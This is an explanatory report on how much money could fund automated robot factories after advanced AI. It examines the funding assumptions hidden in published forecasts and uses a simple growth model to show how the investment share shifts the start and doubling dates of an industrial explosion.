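# How much money could go into robot factories after advanced AI, and what it does to the forecast start date

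## What a funding assumption is and why a forecast of robot-built industry needs one

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output that begins when automated factories can make more automated factories. The term is used in a small literature on what would happen to the physical economy once artificial intelligence could do most mental work. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Some factories would make parts and others would make the machines that produce those parts, so the whole collection, including the robot workers, could reproduce itself without any single robot needing to copy itself.

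Labour limits industrial growth today. A manufacturer that doubles its machine tools without finding more machinists gets little extra output. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), used here to mean AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, would remove that limit. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses nearly the same definition in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so physical work would be automated too. Using US government production tables, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could then double its physical output roughly every year, even with no new technology.

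Economists disagree about how seriously to take this. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate. Binder complains that most economists won't grant the premise of full automation. One widely cited analysis estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade, but it in effect assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. This dispute is mainly about what AI and robots will be able to do. A funding assumption takes those abilities as given and specifies how much money goes into building automated industry each year and who supplies it.

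### Why the first automated factories need outside money

Automated factories that can build their own successors do not yet exist. Somebody will have to buy the first ones from ordinary firms with human employees, such as steel mills, machine-tool makers and construction companies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. They roughly estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock in place of $50,000-a-year employees would pay for itself in under six months. They expect that return to attract a lot of outside capital, so the number of robots could grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow.

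Forethought makes a similar calculation and gets about five months, but explains why that is too short. Today's robot prices cover only the use of existing factory space. Producing robots in large numbers also means paying for new factories, and paying extra to have them quickly. Those two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one. The return still looks enormous, but the upfront investment is much larger than the price of the robots.

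Capital here means machines, buildings and other long-lived equipment, not money waiting for a use. The autonomous sector is the part of the economy whose factories, mines and power plants run without human labour. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the goods and services a nation produces, less the value of those it uses up in producing them. The investment share (θ) is the fraction of GDP that people spend each year on building the autonomous sector. The self-reproduction rate (g) is the yearly rate at which that sector would grow if it reinvested all its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind Binder's essay, calls this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

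Suppose the autonomous sector has $10 billion of capital and a self-reproduction rate of 50% a year. Without outside investment, it adds $5 billion in its next year. If investors spend 1% of US GDP on it that year, they add about $330 billion, which is almost all of the early growth. When the sector's capital reaches $660 billion, its own output adds as much as the investors do. At $10 trillion, it adds $5 trillion a year, and the investors' $330 billion makes little difference.

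A forecast needs a figure for θ as well as one for g. In the simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the investment share doesn't change the long-run growth rate, but more money moves the whole curve earlier. A forecaster who knows only how fast automated industry can copy itself therefore can't say when it will become large enough to notice.

### Flows, stocks and what the money must buy

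The investment share is a flow, so many dollars a year, whereas capital is a stock, the total that exists at one moment. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. It too is a flow, and it adds to the stock only once the builders have finished. (Current AI capex is very large, but most of it buys computing, which is only part of what an autonomous sector needs.)

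The capital-output ratio, written κ, connects the two kinds of quantity. It is the dollars of machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output. Forethought reports that US manufacturing in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "bn", plainly a slip), which gives a ratio of about 2. If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, manufacturing would take about two years to duplicate its capital.

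The autonomous sector has to grow mainly out of new yearly spending rather than by converting existing assets. By Binder's figure, the US economy already has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them to produce things they need, and much of the remainder is housing, which is little help in building a factory. When Binder let his model demolish existing capital and reuse the components, the transition sped up by a few months at most, even when the model recovered an unrealistically high fraction of them.

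The supply of machinery and workers limits what that spending can buy. Binder expects investors in an AGI boom to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods at first, while idle factories come back into use. If their bidding raises equipment prices by half, $300 billion will buy what $200 billion buys today. In his more detailed simulations, which track 71 industries, raising investment above about 70% of the economy's output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings cannot physically expand any faster.

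The present AI boom gives a mild example. In the third quarter of 2026, US investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4% at an annual rate while home building fell 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres displaced home building. The economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), reports the same weakness in housing but doesn't give that cause, and one quarter of data is not enough to establish it. Both report that much of the AI spending went on imports, so it raised US output by less than the amount spent. Imports can make up for an equipment shortage in one country, but not in the world as a whole.

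US GDP ran at a yearly rate of $33.0 trillion in that quarter, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a bulletin from the Republican side of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Private investment took 17.7% of GDP in 2025 and 18.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). At today's GDP, that is a little under $6 trillion a year. Binder uses 18%, and estimates that about 13% of GDP goes into physical capital, meaning structures, equipment and housing. The official components for 2025 add up to slightly less. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts equipment at 5.3% of GDP, and business structures took about 2.9% and housing about 3.9%, which makes roughly 12%, or $4 trillion a year. Software, research and other intellectual property account for the rest of private investment. Binder treats 13% as a rough upper bound on θ because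 the remainder of the economy makes consumer goods and services that a robot factory cannot use. The bound is generous because nearly a third of the physical total is housing, although builders could in principle switch to factories, and because the figures are gross, so they include replacing whatever wears out. But they leave out government investment, which the national accounts list separately, and any extra machinery the country might import.

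### Three sources of money, and how to count one of them twice

AI companies could spend on robots whatever revenue remains after their own costs. Investors and lenders could fund AI companies, robot makers or factory owners by buying shares and bonds or making loans. Governments could pay out of taxes or borrowing, and a military race would give them a strong reason to. The balance between these sources can change quickly. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, forecasts that AI investment will outgrow companies' own cash flows and depend increasingly on debt.

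A forecaster who estimates each source of funding separately and adds up the results can easily count the same dollar twice. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a robot start-up. The start-up spends $6 billion on factories and pays the other $4 billion to an AI company for the software that will run them. The AI company, which for simplicity has no costs, spends its $4 billion on factories too. Total spending on factories is $10 billion, but a forecast that adds "$10 billion from capital markets" to "$4 billion from AI revenue" would put it at $14 billion. The same error can occur with government funding, since a treasury may borrow from a pension fund whose savings the forecaster has already listed under capital markets. The safest method is to count money only when somebody spends it on a machine or a building. Otherwise, a forecaster has to subtract from AI revenue whatever the customers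 paid out of money they had raised from investors.

Loops of this kind are common in the AI industry. Fortune (2026) describes a BIS warning about "circular financing", in which the owners of the largest cloud data centres buy stakes in AI developers, and the developers commit to buying chips or computing power from those owners for years. Such arrangements make up "a sizable share of sector-wide financing and forward revenue", according to the BIS report quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, disclosed $24.1 billion in sales to OpenAI. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI accounted for between 50% and 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026.

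Only part of the $24.1 billion can be Microsoft's own money coming back, because OpenAI also has paying customers and other backers. Outsiders cannot say how large that part is because, as the BIS complains, companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly. Anyone who adds Microsoft's AI revenue to its investment in OpenAI will overstate the total by an unknown amount. Fortune (2025) pointed out that when a supplier invests in its own customers, as the chipmaker Nvidia has done repeatedly, investors may get an inflated idea of the true demand for AI. A revenue forecast that extends the trend will carry any such overestimate forward.

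### Start dates, doubling dates and other markers

In this report, the start date is when the autonomous sector's capital reaches 1% of what it would need to match today's GDP. With a capital-output ratio of 2, matching a $33 trillion economy takes $66 trillion of capital, so the start date comes when the sector has $660 billion. In the example above, this was also when the sector's own output began to add more capital than investors did. With other values of g and θ, the two would happen at different times. The 1% threshold is a convention, but it falls roughly where outside money stops being the main source of new capital.

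The doubling date is when the autonomous sector's output equals today's GDP. Total output will then have doubled if the older economy has stayed about the same size. Both definitions use today's prices. Binder's essay measures physical output instead of GDP, on the grounds that an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices that any conversion between the two depends on.

Published forecasts often use other markers, and the choice of marker can shift a date by years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the economy has no single doubling date, because industries grow at such different speeds. In its simulations, output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, since the US currently makes little of either compared with what fast growth would require. The output of utilities, which Binder considers the best single proxy for the size of the economy, takes 4.3 years to double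 if equipment runs for its present hours and 2.4 years if it runs day and night. Neither figure includes construction delays. A reader who saw the machinery figure in one article and the utilities figure in another might think the two articles disagreed.

Forethought instead tracks how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years, but with abundant AI labour and present-day physical technology, Forethought tentatively expects a doubling to take on the order of one year. It also dates the industrial explosion from an earlier phase, in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold before factories run themselves. An explosion in that sense could be well under way before the start date as defined here. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another marker, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff "slow" if world output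 doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

To make or judge a funding assumption, a forecaster first finds the one that a published forecast already contains and uses a short formula to turn it into a start date. The next step is to estimate how much AI revenues, investors and lenders, and governments could each supply. Real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) matter to these estimates because they are evidence of what investors expect and also part of what a project must pay for its capital. The forecaster then has to divide the money between AI computing and physical machinery, and check how fast builders could turn it into working factories, given the construction lag between paying for a factory and its first output. The forecaster should do all this before running a complete forecast under low, middle and high funding and judging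 how much of the result the evidence supports.

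## Finding the funding assumption in published forecasts

Anyone who forecasts when robots will build factories has to make an assumption about funding, but many forecasters never state it. Some give a table of dollar figures. Others imply it by mentioning strong incentives, or by using a growth rate that would be impossible unless somebody paid for the first factories. Four questions usually reveal the assumption.

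1. Who pays? Find the first point at which somebody makes robots or factories in large numbers, and ask who placed the order. A sentence such as "production scales up" names nobody.
2. How much a year? If the author gives no sum, multiply the number of robots by a price. Check that the result is a yearly flow and not a running total, then divide it by GDP to get an investment share.
3. From what date? Some authors give a calendar year. Others start the clock at AGI, so that any change in their forecast for AGI moves the money as well.
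4. Did the author argue for the sum or presume it? An argued sum depends on something that could have turned out differently, such as a sales figure. If no fact about revenue or interest rates could change the sum, the author has presumed it.

It also helps to check what the money buys, since a trillion dollars spent on data centres is little evidence of spending on robots. The funding assumption is easy to find in Binder's growth model, where the investment share is an input, but harder to find in four works from 2024 and 2025.

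### Spending argued from revenue

The fullest early case for very large spending is *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He estimated world investment in AI at about $150 billion for 2024 and projected that it would roughly double every year, reaching $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. By then, AI would need as much electricity as the United States now generates.

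The starting figure came from company accounts. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was about to reach $25 billion of data-centre sales a quarter, and nearly half the cost of a data centre is for things other than chips. The doubling was a looser guess. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters (the groups of chips that train a single model) to grow threefold a year and total investment to grow somewhat more slowly, "let's say 2x/year".

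He did give a reason to think companies would keep paying. OpenAI's sales had doubled from a yearly rate of $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. If they kept doubling every six months, they would reach $10 billion by about the start of 2025, and on the same naive trend one of the large technology companies would have $100 billion a year of AI revenue by mid-2026. As a check, he supposed that a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought a $100-a-month AI add-on. That would bring in about $140 billion a year.

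Aschenbrenner chose $100 billion because companies such as Google and Microsoft then had total revenues of $100 billion to $300 billion. He reasoned that AI would become their main source of growth, their share prices would rise, and each would be willing to invest hundreds of billions more, some of it borrowed. He expected investment to exceed revenue for as long as each round of spending appeared to pay for the last. He admitted that what happens beyond the $100 billion mark is harder to predict. He pointed to the tens of trillions of dollars that employers pay white-collar workers each year and to a possible government project, and cited wartime borrowing and the British railway boom as precedents for investment on this scale.

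This argument makes investment depend on revenue, but the table has no revenue column, so readers can't tell how much a sales shortfall should lower the later figures. By late 2026, readers could check both.

Aschenbrenner's investment figures have held up well, and his $500 billion for 2026 was probably too low. A paper summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts the capital expenditure of the five largest hyperscalers, the owners of the biggest cloud data centres, at roughly $380 billion in 2025, and estimates $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2026 estimate is about 50% more than his figure, and he had separately predicted more than $1 trillion for 2027. The comparison is imperfect because some of the hyperscalers' money goes on ordinary warehouses and servers, while Aschenbrenner was counting every AI investor in the world. His figures for later years look harder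 to reach. The estimated rise from 2026 to 2027 is 44%, well short of a doubling, and the five companies would have to increase their spending by over 80% the following year to reach $2 trillion on their own in 2028.

The revenue milestone came late, at least at Microsoft. If Microsoft's $24.1 billion of sales to OpenAI made up 50% to 70% of its AI revenue in the year to June 2026, that revenue was $34 billion to $48 billion. Even if it doubled over the twelve months, its yearly rate in June was below $70 billion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is much smaller than the companies Aschenbrenner had in mind, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, a yearly rate of $68 billion. Aschenbrenner's date for the milestone was slightly early even on his own trend, since $2 billion in February 2024, doubling every six months, becomes $100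 billion in December 2026.

The investment arrived early even though the revenue that was meant to attract it was late. Aschenbrenner had allowed for some of this by calling the boom investment-led. But a forecaster who had waited for the $100 billion revenue milestone before predicting $500 billion of investment would have been badly wrong. Expected revenue, which is much harder to quantify, seems to have mattered more than actual revenue.

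Aschenbrenner's sums cover chips, data centres and electricity supply, but not robots, and he mentions humanoid robots only briefly in a footnote. A robot factory could share the power stations, but they are a small part of the spending. He priced 100 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity at about $100 billion, a tenth of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster it would supply. His $8 trillion for 2030 is about twice what the United States now spends each year on structures, equipment and housing together, though his figure is for the whole world. It would be a serious mistake to read it as an investment share for the autonomous sector. His figures are better evidence of how fast investors can increase spending on something they believe in, since on these figures AI spending grew about fivefold in two years.

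### Growth rates without a payer

In their May 2025 Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar leave money out almost entirely. They write that the incentives will be huge and that rival states will compete for the military technology, but they name no investor, yearly sum or calendar date. They estimate in two ways how long a population of robots would take to double.

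In the first, they treat US manufacturing as one large factory that makes factories, which on the figures given earlier would need about two years to duplicate its capital. (A summary table in the note also has its formulas upside down. It divides yearly output by capital, which gives a growth rate, when a doubling time needs capital divided by yearly output.)

They then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they treat this as minor because builders in a hurry have done it faster. The calculation ignores human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of making capital, but they expect round-the-clock running to outweigh that. Finally, they suppose that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The whole reduction from two years to one or less comes from this last step, which is a judgement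 about management that nobody has been able to test.

The second method is to calculate how quickly a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot can work day and night, then by two because AI would direct it as well as the most productive people direct themselves. The robot would therefore do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

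The $100,000 covers only the use of existing factory space, so the note also calculates what new factories would add. A manufacturer who expects a plant to last ten years spreads its cost over ten years of robots. Doubling the robot population in one year requires new plants, and their cost has to be recovered from one year of output. This raises the factory part of each robot's price tenfold, or fivefold if the doubling time is two years. In general, the multiplier is the write-off period divided by the doubling time.

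Davidson and Hadshar judge that the penalty stops mattering at around two years, and a short calculation supports them. Let T be the doubling time in years and s the share of the robot's price that pays for the factory. The robot breaks even when

240,000 × T = 100,000 × [(1 − s) + s × 10/T]

If factory cost were the whole price (s = 1), T would be just over two years. If it were half the price, T would be about a year and a half, and if it were a fifth, a little over one year. The answer therefore depends heavily on s, which the note does not estimate. Doubling in five months would also mean putting up factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years, and builders would charge a great deal for that if they could do it at all. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years, then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's present cost is human mental work that AI would do cheaply.

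Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion is less firm than the one-year figure suggests. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix that supports it ends with "on the order of a few years". Over a decade, a sector grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every year, but only about tenfold if it doubles every three years. Binder also gets about one year from US industry data, but this adds little support because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for drawing their attention to the first method.

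Both methods estimate what this report calls the self-reproduction rate, g, and neither includes an investment share. The write-off penalty arises only because the robots' earnings have to cover the cost of their factories. Investors willing to wait ten years for their money could fund the factories instead, although somebody would still have to supply the steel and concrete in the first year. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to help make the early robots and owners of existing factories to switch them to robot production, and they cite both as reasons for a shorter doubling time. Both kinds of help cost money, so they are assuming that enough funding will be available.

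Benjamin Todd's January 2025 essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* makes much the same assumption but gives enough numbers to estimate the cost. The world's car plants make about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if the plants could produce only half as much weight in robots as in cars, they would still make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks manufacturers could perhaps reach that rate in under five years. The precedent is the Second World War, when car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years.

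In that war, though, governments placed the orders. Todd relies instead on "massive economic incentives", which implies that employers would buy the robots because they cost less than workers. He starts from a price of about $100,000 and an output of perhaps 10,000 robots a year, and assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. A thousandfold increase in output would then bring the price down to about $10,000. Because a robot contains far less material than a car, he thinks the price could eventually fall to about $2,000. At those prices, a billion robots a year would cost between $2 trillion and $10 trillion.

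The same learning curve gives a rough cost for each stage on the way. Suppose production rises tenfold a year for five years, which is about what Todd's timetable requires.

| Robots made in the year | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $48,000 | $5 billion |
| 1 million | $23,000 | $23 billion |
| 10 million | $11,000 | $110 billion |
| 100 million | $5,200 | $520 billion |
| 1 billion | $2,500 | $2.5 trillion |

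The first three years together cost less than $140 billion, a little over a third of what the five hyperscalers invested in 2025. Finding investors for those years looks easy, provided the robots work. But only mass purchases by employers could support the spending in the last two years.

This total leaves out several costs. Todd gives no figure for refitting the car plants. Their owners would also give up most of their present business, and 90 million cars a year at Todd's production cost of about $10,000 each come to $900 billion. The total also omits the cost of running the AI, which Todd estimated in early 2025 might be as much as $10 an hour. For a robot working without a break, that is nearly $90,000 a year, several times the price of the machine once production has grown. He expected this cost to fall about threefold a year and become negligible within six years. Until then, much of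 what employers spent on robots would go to AI companies and data-centre owners, and a forecaster should not count it as money for robot factories unless those companies spend it on them.

If the car plants turn out to be unsuitable, Todd's timetable gets much longer. If production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years, not counting any help from the robots themselves or from better AI. He guesses that superintelligent managers could make an industry grow two to ten times faster than in the past. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a later and more detailed study of the same question, also assumes that capital is no constraint.

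### Trillions from Wall Street

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, does specify who pays for the robots. In the version where the United States and China race, one company has superintelligent AI by December 2027. By mid-2028, both governments have set up special economic zones for factories and laboratories to build weapons faster, with AI as the central planner and most regulation waived. "Wall Street invests trillions of dollars", and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in to do the construction work. At the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

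That one sentence about Wall Street is nearly the whole funding assumption, and it is unclear whether the trillions are a yearly sum or a total. If investors put in $2 trillion to $3 trillion within a year, that would be 6% to 9% of today's US GDP, or between half and three quarters of what the country now spends on structures, equipment and housing. That is below Binder's rough ceiling of 13%, but still enough to affect other builders. The share would be smaller in the scenario itself, because GDP is already growing extremely fast by then.

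The sum is at least large enough to cover the robots. Twelve million a year would cost $1.2 trillion at today's price of about $100,000 each, and only about $120 billion if prices had fallen along Todd's curve. Most of the money would go on factories, laboratories and weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain clearly why people would invest, citing an arms race and early investors who become trillionaires, but they don't estimate how much investors could raise, or at what price.

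They estimate that the zones' doubling time is about a year, or less because the zones can trade with the rest of the economy. One of their reasons is that a car plant today produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. They also refer readers to Forethought for a treatment they largely agree with, so their one-year figure adds little independent support to Davidson and Hadshar's.

The scenario covers computing much more carefully. In *Compute Forecast*, one of its supplements, Romeo Dean (2025) projected world spending on AI data centres of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. He based this on the number of chips that suppliers could make, which he expected to depend on the capacity for packaging chips and making fast memory. He projected that the leading AI company would have revenue of $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. For these figures he continued OpenAI's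 growth at a gradually slowing rate, expecting customers to pay well for AI agents that could work as remote employees. A comparison with the fastest-growing companies in history supported the 2027 figure, although reaching $100 billion so quickly would still have set a record.

Actual figures have so far been at least as high as Dean's forecasts. The hyperscalers' estimated $755 billion for 2026 is above Dean's figure for the whole world, and Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion had already passed the $50 billion Dean expected the leading company to reach by the end of the year.

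Dean's numbers also show that AI revenue could not have paid for the robots in the scenario. In 2027 the leading company takes in $140 billion and spends $100 billion on computing, which leaves $40 billion for salaries and everything else. Its revenue would have to grow enormously within months to supply even $1 trillion by the middle of 2028, so nearly all the early money has to come from outside investors betting on future profits.

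Since then, Kokotajlo's group has revised its dates several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By mid-2026 the group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The update covers AI abilities and includes a new method that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, but it does not revisit who would pay for robots.

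The AI Futures Project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down. Without such a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030, two to three years later than in the 2027 scenario. If investors again followed about six months behind, their trillions would arrive in 2030 or 2031. The funding date moves only because the technology date moved, as one would expect when a forecaster assumes that money follows ability.

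Money doesn't seem to be scarce in the newer scenario either. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discusses a world in which GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and governments cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power. According to a footnote in the scenario, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year, and would rise more without the negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. A shortage of funds would therefore matter only if it held growth below what those limits allow.

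### The four assumptions compared

The only carefully argued spending figures in these works are for computing. For robots, the works give either a vague "trillions" or unit costs from which the reader has to work out the total cost. A forecaster can take a self-reproduction rate from this literature, but will have to estimate the investment share for the autonomous sector some other way.

| Work | Source of money | Yearly sum | Date | Degree of argument |
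|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Technology companies, from AI revenue and borrowing; perhaps a government later | $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028, $8 trillion in 2030, all for computing and its power supply | From 2024 | Argued from revenue up to about 2026, mostly extrapolated after that |
| Todd, January 2025 | Nobody named; employers who buy robots, by implication | None given; $2 trillion to $10 trillion for a billion robots, from his unit costs | Once robots can do many physical jobs, with full output perhaps within five years | Demand argued, funding presumed |
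| AI 2027, April 2025, computing | Cloud and AI companies | $600 billion in 2026, $1 trillion in 2027 | From 2025 | Argued from chip supply and revenue trends |
| AI 2027, April 2025, robots | Wall Street, in zones that governments create | "Trillions", over an unstated period | Mid-2028; about 2030 or 2031 on the group's newer dates | Motive given, sum presumed |
| Forethought, May 2025 | Nobody named | None | Once AI and robots can do all physical work | Presumed |

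## Calculating a start date from the share of output invested

A short model from May 2026 in Damon Binder's series lets a reader change the amount of money and see how the start date changes, which none of these forecasts allows. Binder calls it a toy problem compared with his 71-industry simulations, but it needs only three numbers, and a reader can work through it on a pocket calculator.

### The seeding model

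Binder imagines investors who put a fixed share of GDP into the autonomous sector every year. The sector sells nothing to consumers and puts everything it makes into building more factories. Let K be its capital and Y be GDP, which Binder holds constant. K then grows for two reasons. The capital already there reproduces itself, which adds gK a year, and outsiders buy more, which adds θY a year:

dK/dt = gK + θY

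If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K(t) = (θY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

To see why, add the constant θY/g to K. The sum grows at exactly the rate g, because g × (K + θY/g) is the right-hand side of the first equation. It starts at θY/g, so after t years it has grown to (θY/g) × e^(gt), and subtracting the constant gives K. In the long run, a steady stream of outside money has the same effect on the sector as a single investment of θY/g on the first day. If investors put in 1% of a $33 trillion GDP every year and g is 0.6, the equivalent single investment is $550 billion.

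The doubling date comes when K = κY. Putting that into the solution and rearranging gives:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + κg/θ)

The start date needs only 1% as much capital, so its formula is the same with 0.01κ in place of κ:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + 0.01κg/θ)

Binder finds that the economy would double in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, his rough upper limit, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. The calculations below use κ = 3 and g = 0.6 because the formula then gives 4.5 and 12.5 years, close to Binder's results.

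A κ of 3 is higher than the ratio of 2 for manufacturing because an economy's capital also includes houses, roads and power lines. The higher ratio raises the start-date threshold from $660 billion in the earlier example to $990 billion. Using a ratio of 2 instead would bring the doubling dates forward by about eight months.

The rate g is continuous, meaning that new factories contribute as soon as they exist. A g of 0.6 therefore makes the sector 82% larger after a year, not 60%. For a published doubling time, g is 0.69 divided by the number of years. The one-year doubling time in Forethought's main text gives a g of about 0.7, while the "few years" in its appendix gives 0.23 if read as three years.

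### Where the self-reproduction rate comes from

An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate g. To produce $100 of machines a year, machine makers use $40 of steel and need $100 of installed machines, $10 of which wear out each year. To produce that steel, mills need $80 of installed machines, $4 of which wear out each year. Together, the two industries own $180 of machines and make $100 of new ones a year. Replacing the $14 that wear out leaves $86 for expansion, so g is 86/180, or about 0.48.

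This works only if the machines are divided between the mills and the workshops in the right proportion. Suppose the mills have $120 of the $180 and the workshops have $60. The workshops can then make only $60 of machines, of which $12 replaces worn-out ones, so growth starts at 27% a year, and the mills make more steel than anyone can use. An economy grows at its maximum rate only with one particular mix of industries, and moving to that mix from another takes time.

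*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same for 398 American industries, using the government's input-output tables for 2017. The condition for steady growth is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D gives the equipment it must replace, and B gives the equipment it needs installed. Household consumption is zero. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices of positive numbers, guarantees that one mix of industries can keep growing at the maximum rate. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* has computer code for the general problem.

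In the mix of output that grows fastest, machinery rises from 1.1% of output in the present economy to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

The rate depends heavily on how many hours a week the machines run. Binder takes the present hours from surveys and compares them with three alternatives: plants working at full capacity within their present shifts, plants working around the clock with stops for maintenance (as in a war), and plants that never stop. He then adds costs one at a time, so each row of the table below includes the costs in the rows above it.

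| Costs included | Present hours | Full capacity, present shifts | Around the clock, with maintenance stops | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

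Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The g of 0.6 used here is his figure for running around the clock, counting every cost except consumption. If the owners also consume much of the output, g drops to roughly 0.3.

Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot body and $425,000 for a server and its share of the data centre. Each server can do the mental work of about 130 workers. If robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing, the around-the-clock figure in the second row would fall by less than half, from 0.79 to 0.46. The source of energy has a similar effect. At projected 2030 costs, running everything on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lower the original 0.79 to 0.45, and nuclear power would lower it to 0.50.

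These rates are based on processes that real factories use, which makes them much better evidence than guesses. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he distrusts, the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The result is therefore not specific to the United States, but this check applies the same method to similar economies, so it cannot reveal a fault in the method. One weakness is that the official figures for installed capital cover only about 70 broad industries. The calculation gives each of the 398 detailed industries the figure for its parent group, so a machine-tool maker may appear to need more or less equipment than it does.

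The rates also assume that robots take over today's jobs and change nothing else. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets production methods change and raises his central estimate to between 1 and 2 a year. The change he trusts most is removing offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and everything else that exists only because people work there. With delays included, that raises g from 0.68 to 0.88. (The 0.68 differs a little from the table because he re-estimates the delays industry by industry and leaves out the more expensive mining and energy.) The other gains are more speculative, and include building cheap machines that wear out quickly and going back to methods from as early as 1947, which used more labour and less equipment. A cautious forecaster has good reason to stay near 0.6, and would need to justify anything much above 1.

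### Dates at different levels of funding

The dates in the following table are this report's own calculations from the two formulas, with κ = 3 and a GDP of $33 trillion. They are in years after the day when robots can do all the work and the investment begins.

| Investment share (θ) | Dollars a year | Start date, g = 0.6 | Doubling date, g = 0.6 | Start date, g = 0.3 | Doubling date, g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
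| 13% | $4.3 trillion | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| 5% | $1.65 trillion | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| 1% | $330 billion | 1.7 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | $33 billion | 4.9 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 22.7 |

The doubling date changes only logarithmically with the investment share. When g is 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays it by up to 3.8 years, whether the share falls from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. A sector with less money has to double in size a few more times, and each doubling takes little more than a year.

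The start date behaves differently because outside investors buy most of the early capital. If they invest 13% of GDP a year, they could buy the whole $990 billion in twelve weeks, and self-reproduction saves them only a few days. By the time the sector reaches the threshold, they have paid for 94% of its capital. That share falls to 57% if they invest 1% of GDP a year, and to 16% if they invest 0.1%. At 0.1%, or $33 billion a year, reaching the threshold takes five years with self-reproduction and would take thirty without it.

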